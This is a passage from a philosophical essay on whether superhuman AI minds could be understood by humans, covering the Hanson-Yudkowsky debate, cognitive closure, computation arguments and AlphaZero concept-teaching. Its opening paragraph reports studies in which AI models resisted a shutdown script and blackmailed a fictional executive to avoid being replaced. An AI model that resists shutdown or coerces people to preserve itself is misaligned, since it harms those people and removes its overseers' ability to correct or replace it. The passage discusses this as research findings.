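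Omohundro's argument predicts this behaviour, since a model can't finish its problems after a shutdown. But companies also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks despite obstacles, and such a model might treat a shutdown script as another obstacle without having any general tendency to preserve itself. Telling these explanations apart requires varying the goal. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues for the AI company Anthropic, did this with sixteen models placed in a fictional company. Many of the models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, under several different assigned goals, and some did so even when the replacement would have pursued the same goal. These results fit convergence better than the results from the maths problems do. However, the researchers had written the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way to avoid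 replacement, and the models may have been imitating characters in the human writing they were trained on.

### Which ideas carry over to new cases?

Each of these predictions applies a familiar idea to a kind of mind that nobody has observed. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for weeks on their shared blog about which ideas can be trusted so far outside past experience. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republishes the exchange. The immediate question was whether a single AI project might improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world.

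Hanson began from the history of economic growth. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years since the rise of industry. Growth therefore sped up nearly 280-fold with the move to farming and 60-fold with the move to industry. After another speedup of that size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson expected this growth to be spread across a whole economy, as it was before, and not concentrated in one machine.

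Yudkowsky objected that every figure in this series came from a world run by human brains. Suppose that progress depends on the number of researchers in one theory, and on how clever they are in another. The number of researchers has grown enormously, while their brains have stayed about the same. The historical record therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if brains improved, and both theories can fit it equally well but lead to completely different predictions about a superhuman machine. He preferred to reason about causes, even if this gave him only loose, qualitative conclusions.

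Hanson replied that it is far too easy to invent new theories. He argued that we should test them on familiar subjects, where we have plenty of data, and apply only those that pass to less familiar subjects like this one. He thought the standard ideas of economics had passed, while Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improving intelligence had not.

Both had a point. Hanson's rule guards against theories that merely sound good, but a theory can pass every local test only because the tests never varied what is about to change. Conservation of energy is the safest to rely on, because physicists have tested it under many different conditions. Supply and demand has passed many tests, but all of them involved human buyers and sellers. The argument for convergent goals has been tested the least, although its conclusions would matter more than those of the other two.

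Yudkowsky had anticipated the difficulty in September 1998, when he posted a parody of the Singularity debate in the style of the King James Bible. In it, Vinge the mathematician sees models breaking down, Hanson the economist sees a rapid but knowable revolution, and Yudkowsky sees intelligence as the source of all power. Most of the debaters know a little about one another's subjects, but each trusts his own the most.

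An outsider also can't settle the matter by checking who has the best record. *How We're Predicting AI* compared past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that no category of predictor, expert or otherwise, stood out. It also found some evidence for an old joke in the field, that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away. Dates are probably harder to predict than the effect of copying on wages, so this doesn't show whether Hanson's economics or Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence is right. But it gives little reason to believe either man because of his profession.

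## Are there thoughts that no unaided human could have?

You can predict who will win a chess game, or how wages will change, without following anyone's thoughts. Whether people could follow a greater mind's thoughts if it explained them is a separate question. Someone who can't follow an explanation may lack the time or memory for it, or may have the wrong kind of mind. Taking notes and having ten more years to study would help with a lack of memory or time, but wouldn't help Finney's ant, which has the wrong kind of mind.

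### A figure with a thousand sides

In the sixth of his *Meditations* (1641), the French philosopher René Descartes considered the chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides. He could picture all three sides of a triangle at once, but when he tried to picture a chiliagon he got only a confused many-sided shape that could equally have been a figure with ten thousand sides. Yet he understood that a chiliagon has a thousand sides as well as he understood that a triangle has three.

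We can use geometry to work out further details. The angles inside a figure with *n* sides add up to (*n* − 2) × 180 degrees, so those of a chiliagon add up to 179,640 degrees. It has 498,500 diagonals. If you draw a regular one inside a circle with a radius of one metre, each side is about 6.3 millimetres long, and the middle of each side is about 0.005 millimetres from the circle. Nobody could see the difference between the drawing and a circle, but a schoolchild with a calculator can work it out.

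Descartes distinguished imagination, by which he meant picturing, from understanding. People who call the future unimaginable often mean only that they can't picture it, which is a weak reason to stop thinking about it. Nobody can picture a billion copies of one programmer, but Hanson could still work out how they would affect wages.

But Descartes already had the concepts of a side, an angle and a number, and the chiliagon only required larger numbers. Someone who couldn't count would have had no way to begin. Several philosophers have argued that humans are in the same position with some part of reality.

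### Minds that lack the concept

Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, gave the best-known example in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974). Bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their cries. A zoologist can learn everything about the echoes and the bat's brain and still not know what the experience is like for the bat. Nagel concluded that there are facts beyond the reach of human concepts. He pointed out that the infinite numbers Georg Cantor discovered in the nineteenth century would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone first. He added that there might also be facts that humans could never grasp, however long the species lasted, because of how our minds work.

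Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, called this condition "epistemic boundedness" in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A mind learns by choosing among hypotheses, and its structure limits which ones it can frame. Fodor also held that people never acquire a really new concept by learning a language, because they are born with every concept they will ever express. That view implies a limit in principle on what people can think. Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, mocked the view for implying that Aristotle was born with the concept of an airplane and "just never got around to using" it.

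The British philosopher Colin McGinn gave the idea its usual definition and name, cognitive closure. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys, for example, can't form the concept of an electron, though electrons are real. A mind can also recognize a problem but be closed to its solution. McGinn imagined a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It would notice that water freezes and wood burns but would never understand why, because the explanation involves atoms it can't perceive.

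He thought humans are in this situation about how the brain produces consciousness. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains why it is conscious.
2. We could find that property only by introspection, by observing the brain, or by inference from what we observe there.
3. Introspection shows us our conscious states but not how they depend on the brain.
4. Our senses show us things arranged in space, and no spatial property would make the link to consciousness intelligible.
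5. Inference from observations of the brain gives us only what we need to explain those observations, and we never need consciousness for that.
6. Therefore we can never grasp the property.

McGinn compared the inference in step 5 to the way people arrived at the idea of a molecule, by imagining much smaller versions of objects they could see. Smaller versions of what a surgeon sees in a brain would explain consciousness no better than the originals. Using Nagel's example of bats, he also argued that a full theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces a bat's experience. Anyone who understood the theory would therefore have to understand the experience, which he thought humans can't do.

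He thought the missing theory would be as ordinary as the one that links the liver to bile, and that consciousness seems miraculous only because of how our minds work.

The argument depends mostly on step 5, and there is reason to question that step because it restricts the data. Scientists who study consciousness compare brain recordings with what people report experiencing. Explaining the two together might require concepts that explaining either alone would not, and McGinn gives little reason to rule this out. He also admits that an earlier pessimist, John Locke, was probably wrong to think in the seventeenth century that the true science of matter was forever beyond human reach.

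Dennett complained that McGinn had declared the problem hopeless without looking at what researchers were doing. McGinn had written that a solution would need a level of description that was neither physical nor about how things feel. Dennett replied that cognitive scientists already had one, the level at which engineers describe software. Many philosophers think a description of software would also fail to explain how things feel.

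Even if McGinn is right, his example gives little support to the event horizon claim. He distinguished problems that are closed to some minds, as arithmetic is to armadillos, from problems that are closed to every possible mind, and left open which kind this one is. In a footnote he added that a large increase in general intelligence wouldn't help. Our descendants couldn't solve the problem, he argued, however big their frontal lobes grew, as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. An ultraintelligent machine that learned about the world through cameras might therefore be as stuck as we are. A mind would have to be built differently to solve the problem, but it might not need to be cleverer.

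### Questions nobody can ask

Dennett thought the comparison with monkeys was weak, because a monkey can't understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer. "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit," he wrote. People do understand what they are asking about consciousness, so he wanted McGinn to give an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer. McGinn had suggested that children are like this "for a while", but they can come to understand the answer as they grow up.

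This is a good reply to McGinn, but it leaves a worse possibility open. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raises it in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022). He wonders whether something is as far beyond us as the idea of a question is beyond a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature. If so, nobody would be baffled by it, so our lack of bafflement would be no evidence that we are missing nothing.

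One of his reasons for suspecting a limit is evolutionary. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and natural selection favored using that energy for abilities that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which didn't include understanding the whole of reality. His other reason is that people write all their mathematics and science as finite strings of symbols, much as they speak in finite strings of sounds. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the universe fitted the format that humans use for conversation.

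The evolutionary argument shows that we have no guarantee of understanding everything, but it doesn't show that we will fail to. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, warns that people often jump from the claim that biology constrains our thinking to the conclusion that some truths are beyond our understanding. Physicists developed quantum mechanics even though our ancestors had no use for it.

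Part of the point about strings can be proved. Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than finite strings of symbols, so in any one language with fixed meanings, almost all real numbers have no description. The same limit applies to an ultraintelligent machine that writes finite strings, however long they are. People can still refer to all the undescribed numbers at once and prove things about them, so these numbers are more like the telephone before anyone had built one, which people could have understood, than like taxation, which an ant cannot understand.

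Wolpert also asks how anyone could test for such a limit. A person can't list the things she is unable to conceive. The best she could do is meet another mind that has the missing concepts, but the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we could never recognise a mind whose concepts were wholly beyond us.

### Davidson's argument about translation

Davidson's essay "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) attacks the idea that there could be a complete set of concepts with nothing in common with ours. A simplified version goes like this:

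1. A set of concepts goes with a language, so a wholly alien set would go with a language we couldn't translate at all.
2. To count as a language that describes the world, it must contain many true sentences.
3. We have no grasp of what makes a sentence true that is independent of translating it.
4. Therefore we can make no sense of a language that is largely true but wholly untranslatable.

The third step comes from the logician Alfred Tarski. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. To explain when the German sentence is true, we have to translate it into English. Davidson thought that without the translation, we would mean nothing by calling the sentence true.

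Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining that everyone alive had a permanent mental age of nine. They could talk, but none of them could ever understand electromagnetism or Gödel's theorem. One philosopher among them suspects that the world has features nobody can understand, and another argues, as Davidson did, that this suspicion makes no sense. We know that the first philosopher is right, and it's hard to see why our own position should be any different.

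Davidson considered the objection that we might be able to translate the language of Saturn, and the Saturnians the language of Pluto, even if we couldn't translate the language of Pluto ourselves. He replied that we would have no way of telling that the Saturnians were translating. This reply is less convincing for posthumans, because we could follow their history. If an uploaded English novelist improved her own mind in a hundred steps, and each version could translate the one before, we would have good reason to think that the last version still had thoughts, even if we stopped understanding them at the fortieth.

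Davidson's argument rules out only a complete failure of translation. A posthuman would presumably count things and have a word for hydrogen. There is some evidence that minds with very different origins come to share concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be read accurately from the activity inside its network. That finding is about the concepts that are shared, and Davidson gives no reason to think that the unshared part must be small.

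### One step a second

The best-known argument against a limit in principle comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any calculation that any other computing machine can, given the right instructions and enough paper tape. A patient person with a pencil can follow the same instructions. So if an ultraintelligent machine is a computer, a person could in principle carry out every step of its thinking.

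Damien Sullivan (1996) used this argument in *PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky* against Yudkowsky's doctrine that greater minds are incomprehensible. He allowed that there might be ideas too big for a human memory, and Powers that think much faster than we do. He compared these differences to the one between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes, about four thousand times as much. He thought a difference in kind would be like the one between a wristwatch and a computer, and he saw no reason to believe that anything stood that far above us. His "very vague thesis" was that all undamaged human beings, and other intelligent creatures, share the same "area of comprehensibility", though he added that he might never know if he was wrong.

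That December, Yudkowsky replied to a later message from Sullivan. He didn't dispute the theory, but called it "practically irrelevant" because a human brain would take so long to simulate even the basic ideas of a Power.

The arithmetic supports his view. Suppose a machine runs at 10¹⁵ steps a second, which is slower than the largest supercomputers. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so a person working at one step a second, without sleep, would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the machine's computation. Reproducing an hour of it would take 114 billion years, about eight times the age of the universe. A person who made only one mistake in every million steps would make a billion mistakes in reproducing the first second. The person would also need paper, because Turing's result assumes unlimited storage and a human brain alone isn't universal in Turing's sense.

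*At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out that a limit of time can become permanent. If a civilisation must solve a problem to survive and can't solve it soon enough, nobody will be left to solve it later.

If the steps could be divided perfectly, eight billion people would need about thirty-five hours to do what the machine does in one second. But each person would only have followed rules for their share of the steps, so probably none of them would understand what they had computed together.

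The American philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with his Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to match incoming symbols with symbols to send out. He gives perfect answers in Chinese without understanding any of them. The usual reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Even if that's true, it doesn't help Sullivan, because the person with the pencil would be part of a system that has the Power's thought but wouldn't have it himself.

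So someone who argues from universal computation has to add a claim about understanding. The claim might be that any idea breaks into pieces small enough for a person to hold in mind, and that she can reassemble them and see why the result is true. Some evidence supports this. Most people can hold only about four new items in mind at once, but practice turns groups of items into single ones. A chess master sees a castled king as one thing, where a beginner sees a king, a rook and three pawns. Mathematicians do the same when they introduce a definition. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that moving to a stronger formal system can shorten some proofs enormously.

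Nobody has shown that the process works for everything. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to settle whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². This can be done for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825. The proof took up 200 terabytes, which someone reading 25 characters a second would need about a quarter of a million years to read. Anyone can understand the question and the answer, and a programmer can understand how the computer checked the cases, but no one can explain why the colouring fails at 7,825. Somebody may yet find a short proof. If there isn't one, an ultraintelligent machine might be able to take in the whole proof at once and find it illuminating.

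### Explainers and their tools

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, thinks there is no such limit. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. He was replying to the astronomer Martin Rees, who has long suspected the opposite. In a passage quoted by Scientific American, Rees suggested that some of the ideas we would need to understand the physical world completely may be beyond us, much as Darwin's theory of evolution is beyond a monkey.

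Deutsch answered that if our brains are merely too slow or too small, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If no amount of speed or memory would be enough, he thought, then Rees is claiming that the world is inexplicable, which is no better than believing in the supernatural.

The trouble is with the second half, because something we can't explain may still have an explanation. McGinn insists that consciousness has a natural explanation, which a differently built mind might find easy. To rule this out, Deutsch needs his further view that there is only one way to create explanations, by guessing and then criticising the guesses, and that any creature able to do this can do it without limit. He compares it to systems of numerals. Adding a few symbols to a tally extends it a little each time, but with the right rules, ten digits can write every whole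 number. If explanation works like that, humans have already crossed the only threshold that matters. This would account for how a species of hunter-gatherers came to understand the insides of stars, but it remains a conjecture. Even the numerals have a limit, since Cantor showed that finite strings of them can't represent every real number.

A more cautious optimism rests on tools that extend human abilities. Boudry points out in The Conversation that nobody can see X-rays or feel gravitational waves, but people with the right equipment can detect both. Dennett had already made the same point about thinking. He supposed that our brains couldn't manage long division, let alone calculus, without pencil and paper or a blackboard, and he counted language as the first and greatest of these tools.

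Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, argue that such tools are open-ended because people can combine them. A telescope, a camera and a computer together will show things that none of them would show alone. They therefore put the burden of proof on the "new mysterians" (McGinn and those who agree with him), who should show, for every supposed mystery, that no possible combination of tools would bring us any closer to a solution.

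Nobody could survey every possible combination of tools, so this demand guarantees that the optimists win. An open-ended process can also leave things out. For example, adding even numbers together never produces an odd one, however long it continues. Still, the argument counts against inferring a permanent limit from what an unaided brain can do, and most comparisons with monkeys rely on that inference.

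The argument also makes it harder to say what an unaided human is. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. He looks up a museum's address there, whereas someone else would remember it. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. If they're right, few people who can read and write have thought unaided since childhood.

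But Otto understood what he wrote in the notebook. If he instead carried a superhuman machine and read out its answers, he could do many new things but might understand none of them, like the man in Searle's Chinese room. A tool extends a person's understanding only if he ends up grasping more than he did before. We could test whether the machine had done this for Otto by taking it away and seeing what he had learned.

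### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues at Oxford and Google DeepMind looked in AlphaZero for chess ideas that human players lacked. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles.

They began by defining a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. When AlphaZero thinks about a position, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared a continuation it preferred with ones it had rejected, and searched for the simplest direction *v* that told them apart:

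minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every move *t*

Here *z*⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and *z*⁻ is its activity along a rejected one. The inequality requires the preferred line to score at least as high on the concept as the rejected one at each move. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s components, pushes most of them to zero, to keep the concept as free of irrelevant information as possible.

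Most of the directions they found were useless for teaching or already familiar to human players. The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games and dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because human play accounted for them too well, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

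Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, first trying to solve puzzles based on them, then studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally trying new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
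|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. A grandmaster developed his bishop to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else, where it provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The benefit of this seemingly pointless detour comes several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade, and come out ahead because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Another of its puzzles drew the comment that the key plan was "not natural".

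Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and with four players it can hardly be more than that. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts tested, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If the teaching had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But eight rises and two falls with a net gain of eleven puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The gain may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

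The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games, so the players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. The researchers think this is less likely with grandmasters, whose work involves looking for hidden ideas. The final puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers chose at random which ones came first.

A larger difficulty is how the researchers chose the concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, described the knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That fits the concepts the grandmasters learned, but the researchers had deliberately kept the ones that were easy to teach to another network, so the experiment provides little evidence about the ones they discarded. An experiment like this can show that a particular idea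 is within human reach, but it can't show that an idea is unlearnable, because a player who fails four puzzles after a short period of study may need more time or a better teacher.

It is also unclear how much the players understood. They could apply the ideas to new positions, which Searle's man could not do with a new rulebook. But neither they nor the researchers could state exactly what some of the concepts were. The researchers described them, but warned that their descriptions might not capture the concepts' full depth. The lack of an exact statement may not matter much, since grandmasters often can't explain their best human ideas either.

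Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its thirty-seventh move in the second game surprised observers. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) later used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. Quality had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also began to choose moves that nobody had tried before. Some of the improvement must come from memorising the programs' openings, but the professionals played without a machine's help, and Shin's team found improvement even in moves that departed from earlier play.

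## Is there a Shock Level Five?

On his 1999 page, Yudkowsky joked that if there was a Shock Level Five, he wasn't sure he wanted to know about it.

In the joke, a fifth level is one more step of the same kind, a set of ideas that would unsettle even someone who is calm about Jupiter brains. Such ideas may well exist. In July 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it, an idea that became known as Roko's basilisk. It could only frighten someone who already took SL4 seriously, and it did distress some readers. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic from the site for several years. He later said that he had never thought the argument worked, but that people shouldn't spread ideas that might harm whoever hears them. If Level Five consisted of ideas like this one, a researcher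 could find them by asking Singularitarians what still upsets them.

Documented proposals for a fifth level are rare. Bostrom once mentioned reasoning from first principles "at SL4, or SL15, or whatever", and thought it might be at least as error-prone as reasoning by analogy. He seems to have meant only that the subject was very strange, and he did not describe levels 5 through 15.

The transhumanist writer Amon Twyman worked out a proposal for Level Five in a 2010 paper, which he later published in six parts. His Level Five consists of what unmodified humans cannot perceive or predict, regardless of how alarming it is.

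### Learning about ultraviolet light

Twyman's argument runs roughly like this:

1. What humans can know is bounded by what they can perceive.
2. Augmented senses would take in things that no unmodified human can perceive.
3. Acquiring such senses could therefore reveal a threshold between human and posthuman experience.
4. Level Five is whatever lies past that threshold, where unmodified humans can neither perceive nor predict.

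The history of light is a problem for step 1. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel used thermometers to measure the temperature of the colours cast by a prism, and found that a thermometer just past the red end, where he could see nothing, grew warmer still. Johann Ritter, a German physicist who believed that nature was full of symmetries, heard about this and looked past the violet end. In 1801 he found that silver chloride darkened there even faster than in violet light. Both men made their discoveries without a new sense, by finding a way for something invisible to leave a visible mark and then reasoning back to the cause.

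Twyman anticipated this objection. He grants that inferred knowledge is valid, but says it differs in kind from knowledge gained by perceiving. A well-known thought experiment supports him. In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour from books. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something. Philosophers still dispute whether she has learned a new fact or only a new way to grasp facts she already knew.

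But this concession considerably weakens Twyman's argument. If Ritter's knowledge counts, human knowledge isn't bounded by human perception, and the threshold in step 3 limits what humans can experience, not which facts they can know. Unmodified humans couldn't see ultraviolet, but they would still know what it is, what it does to skin and how strong it will be tomorrow at noon.

Some people have already crossed a small threshold of this sort, and their friends still understand them without trouble. The lens of the human eye blocks most ultraviolet light before it reaches the retina. People who have had a lens removed in cataract surgery, and have no replacement that filters ultraviolet, can often see some of it, usually as a pale blue or violet.

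Monkeys provide a better case, because they gained a kind of colour vision they had never had. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso and colleagues reported adding the gene for a missing pigment to the eyes of adult squirrel monkeys that had been red-green colour-blind from birth. Some months later, the monkeys could pick out coloured patches that they had previously confused with grey. Nobody knows what the new colours look like to a monkey, but the researchers could predict which patches the monkeys should learn to tell apart because they knew which pigment they had added.

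There is a more general reason to doubt that new senses would reveal facts that people without them could not learn. A sense organ is a physical detector, so an engineer could in principle build an instrument that responds to the same things and connect it to a dial that an unmodified person could read.

Twyman's case is stronger if it concerns what people notice. Ritter looked for invisible rays because Herschel had just found some and Ritter had a theory about symmetry. With eyes like a bee's, he would have found ultraviolet by walking into a garden. The petals of a black-eyed Susan look plain yellow to us, but in ultraviolet they have a dark ring around the centre, and botanists needed special photographs to find such patterns. A posthuman with dozens of extra senses might notice connections that would never occur to anyone reading the same data from dials. That would give it a large practical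 advantage, but we could still understand those connections once the posthuman had pointed them out.

Twyman's definition also combines perceiving with predicting, but we can sometimes do one without the other. We can forecast ultraviolet levels without seeing ultraviolet light, and we can watch a lottery machine without being able to predict which ball will drop. Even things that we can neither perceive nor predict may be ordinary. About fifteen radioactive potassium atoms decay every second in a banana. No unmodified human can perceive any one of these decays or predict which atom will decay next, but physicists understand the process well and shoppers don't find it shocking. To exclude these decays from Level Five, Twyman would have to restrict it to things that humans can't learn about by any means, including inference. His argument about the senses gives little reason to think that such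 things exist, so he would need something like McGinn's cognitive closure instead.

### Asking for an example

If Level Five is restricted in this way, one example might be a posthuman society whose members merge and divide so often that nobody can count them. But readers can understand that description, and a Singularitarian could discuss it comfortably, so it belongs in SL4 with the Jupiter brains. The same is true of any other example, because giving one means describing it. Level Five therefore seems to be either empty or impossible for anyone to discuss, including the people who say it exists.

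The Irish philosopher George Berkeley used a similar puzzle in 1713. In his *Three Dialogues*, one character claims that he can easily conceive of a tree that nobody is thinking about. The other replies that the first character is thinking about it himself. Berkeley took this as evidence that nothing exists outside a mind.

Graham Priest, a British-born logician, gives the puzzle a general form in *Beyond the Limits of Thought* (1995). He argues that whenever philosophers try to draw a boundary around everything that people can conceive, describe or know, they run into the same pair of claims. Applied to Level Five, the claims go like this:

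1. Transcendence: take everything that humans can conceive of. Something lies outside it, which we can call X.
2. Closure: we have just conceived of X, as the thing that lies outside. So X is inside.

Priest showed that many paradoxes in logic share this structure. One of them concerns the smallest whole number that nobody can name in fewer than twenty words. There must be such a number, since English has a limited vocabulary and so a limited number of phrases that short, while there are infinitely many whole numbers. By definition, no phrase of fewer than twenty words names it. But "the smallest whole number that nobody can name in fewer than twenty words" has thirteen words and seems to name it. Priest concludes that some contradictions at the limits of thought are true. Few logicians agree, and most try to find a fault in one of the two conflicting claims.

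The argument about Level Five has a fairly simple fault, because "conceive of" can mean either referring to something or grasping its nature. Detectives investigating a burglary can refer to "the burglar" without knowing who it is. In the same way, we can refer to X as "something humans can't conceive of" without having any idea what X is. If Level Five contains things whose nature we can't grasp, then closure fails, because we learn nothing about X's nature from that description.

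This doesn't solve the puzzle about the number, because the phrase there does seem to pick out one particular number. It also doesn't help anyone who insists that Level Five contains things we can't even refer to, because the phrase "things we can't even refer to" refers to them, which brings back Priest's contradiction. A defender of Level Five should therefore make the more modest claim.

Yudkowsky came close to the same distinction in *The Singularitarian Principles*. He separated the Singularity-dream, which he called a "human concept", from the Singularity-event, and wrote that the dream is "nothing like" the event. On this view, SL4 would contain only what people say about the event, including the examples in his own list. All of that belongs to the dream, and the event would be Level Five. But "nothing like" is too strong. A person can know that her idea of something is incomplete,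 but to know that it is entirely wrong she would have to compare it with the real thing.

The lack of examples is no reason to think that Level Five is empty. In 1963 the American logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that can be illustrated with the hairs on Descartes's head. Their number when he died was odd or even, and presumably nobody will ever know which. So either "The number was odd, and nobody ever knows it" or "The number was even, and nobody ever knows it" is true. But nobody can know this truth, because knowing the first half of the sentence would make the second half false.

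However, we are sure about the hairs because we already know that every whole number is odd or even. We have no comparable reason to be sure that anything is at Level Five. The puzzle of description only removes an objection to the idea that something is.

### Being calm about nothing in particular

Even if some things belong in Level Five, it can't be another level on Yudkowsky's scale. Yudkowsky meant his levels to measure which ideas people are at ease with, and people have to be able to think about an idea to be at ease with it. Twyman's Level Five consists of things unmodified humans can't think about in any detail, so no unmodified human can be at ease with it or shocked by it.

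Level Five contains only scenarios that nobody can come up with. The Foresight Institute's self-test therefore doesn't help, because nobody has a Level Five scenario to judge as boring or flaky. The former Singularitarian who commented on *shock levels are point estimates* was comfortable with "as wild a scenario as you care to come up with", but that doesn't include anything in Level Five.

A logician might say that everybody is already at Level Five. In standard logic, "Every unicorn in this room is asleep" counts as true if the room has no unicorns. Likewise, a person who can't contemplate any Level Five idea takes all the ones she contemplates in stride. The same is true of a newborn baby, so the level is useless for sorting audiences.

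Being calm about the statement alone that some things are forever beyond human understanding should not count as Level Five, because the supposed top level would then be easier to accept than SL2. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury wrote that God is greater than anything people can think of, and churches have taught something similar to ordinary congregations ever since. A farmer who has never heard of nanotechnology, and so is at SL0 on Yudkowsky's scale, may find the thought a comfort.

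The word "unmodified" allows an exception. Someone with the right senses or the right kind of brain could think about the contents of Level Five and be calm or shocked about them. Level Five would be a proper shock level for her, though not for anyone who reads Yudkowsky's page today, and she might have a Level Six of her own.

### Lorrey's horizon

Mike Lorrey, a subscriber to the Extropians list, had already suggested something like this in September 1998, in his contribution to the posts by Finney and colleagues. He thought the Singularity was "not a destination, but the horizon of any man's vision of the future". He argued that people become more intelligent as they approach it, so they can imagine more and the horizon moves away. He concluded that the Singularity "will NEVER be reached".

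He drew a chart of advancement against time, with the observer at the origin. Everyone on the curve sees the stretch around themselves as human, the part below as animal and the part above as superhuman. When an observer moves up, the labels move too. Lorrey argued that some people alive in 1998 must already have found internet civilisation superhumanly incomprehensible, while its members saw them as savages. Damien Broderick replied that this was no doubt why such people used "awe-struck terms of worship" like "geek" and "nerd".

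Broderick's joke makes a fair point. People who had never been online in 1998 were more like the monk with the telephone than like Finney's ant. They needed experience rather than a better brain, and billions of them have since learned to use the internet. Lorrey's example therefore shows a horizon moving within the range of ordinary human minds, but it is little evidence of whether a horizon would also move beyond that range.

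Lorrey's conclusion also depends on how quickly foresight improves. Suppose people can imagine ten steps of progress ahead and the world takes one step a year. They can then see ten years into the future. If augmentation doubles their foresight to twenty steps, but the world now takes ten steps a year, they can see only two years ahead. Lorrey assumed that better foresight would make up for faster change, but gave no reason why the two should balance.

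Lorrey expected people to advance at different rates, so that whole civilisations would become incomprehensible to each other, a generation gap "in the extreme". They would differ in the version number of each person's "operating system". He told his readers not to feel bad, because there would always be "niches and reservations" for those who stayed behind. The horizon wouldn't recede at all for people on a reservation. Lorrey's view is therefore compatible with Twyman's, because Twyman's limit applies to unmodified humans and Lorrey was describing modified ones.

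### Would anyone arrive?

Vinge agreed with much of this. Three days later he replied that a person who became greater than human would "regard the singularity more properly as a horizon", and that augmented people might take the change in stride. He also liked that "horizon" implied continuing change. But he thought it also implied that the same person would persist throughout, which he doubted if the change was large or fast enough.

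Vinge's example was a four-cell human embryo. You could describe the child it becomes as an enhanced version of the embryo, but he thought it would be odd to say that the embryo's horizon had receded.

One weakness of the embryo example is that an embryo has no thoughts, memories or plans, so no one is lost when it becomes a child. Adults who augment themselves would have something to lose. But people already go through large changes without disappearing. Few people think their two-year-old self died, even though hardly anyone remembers being that age.

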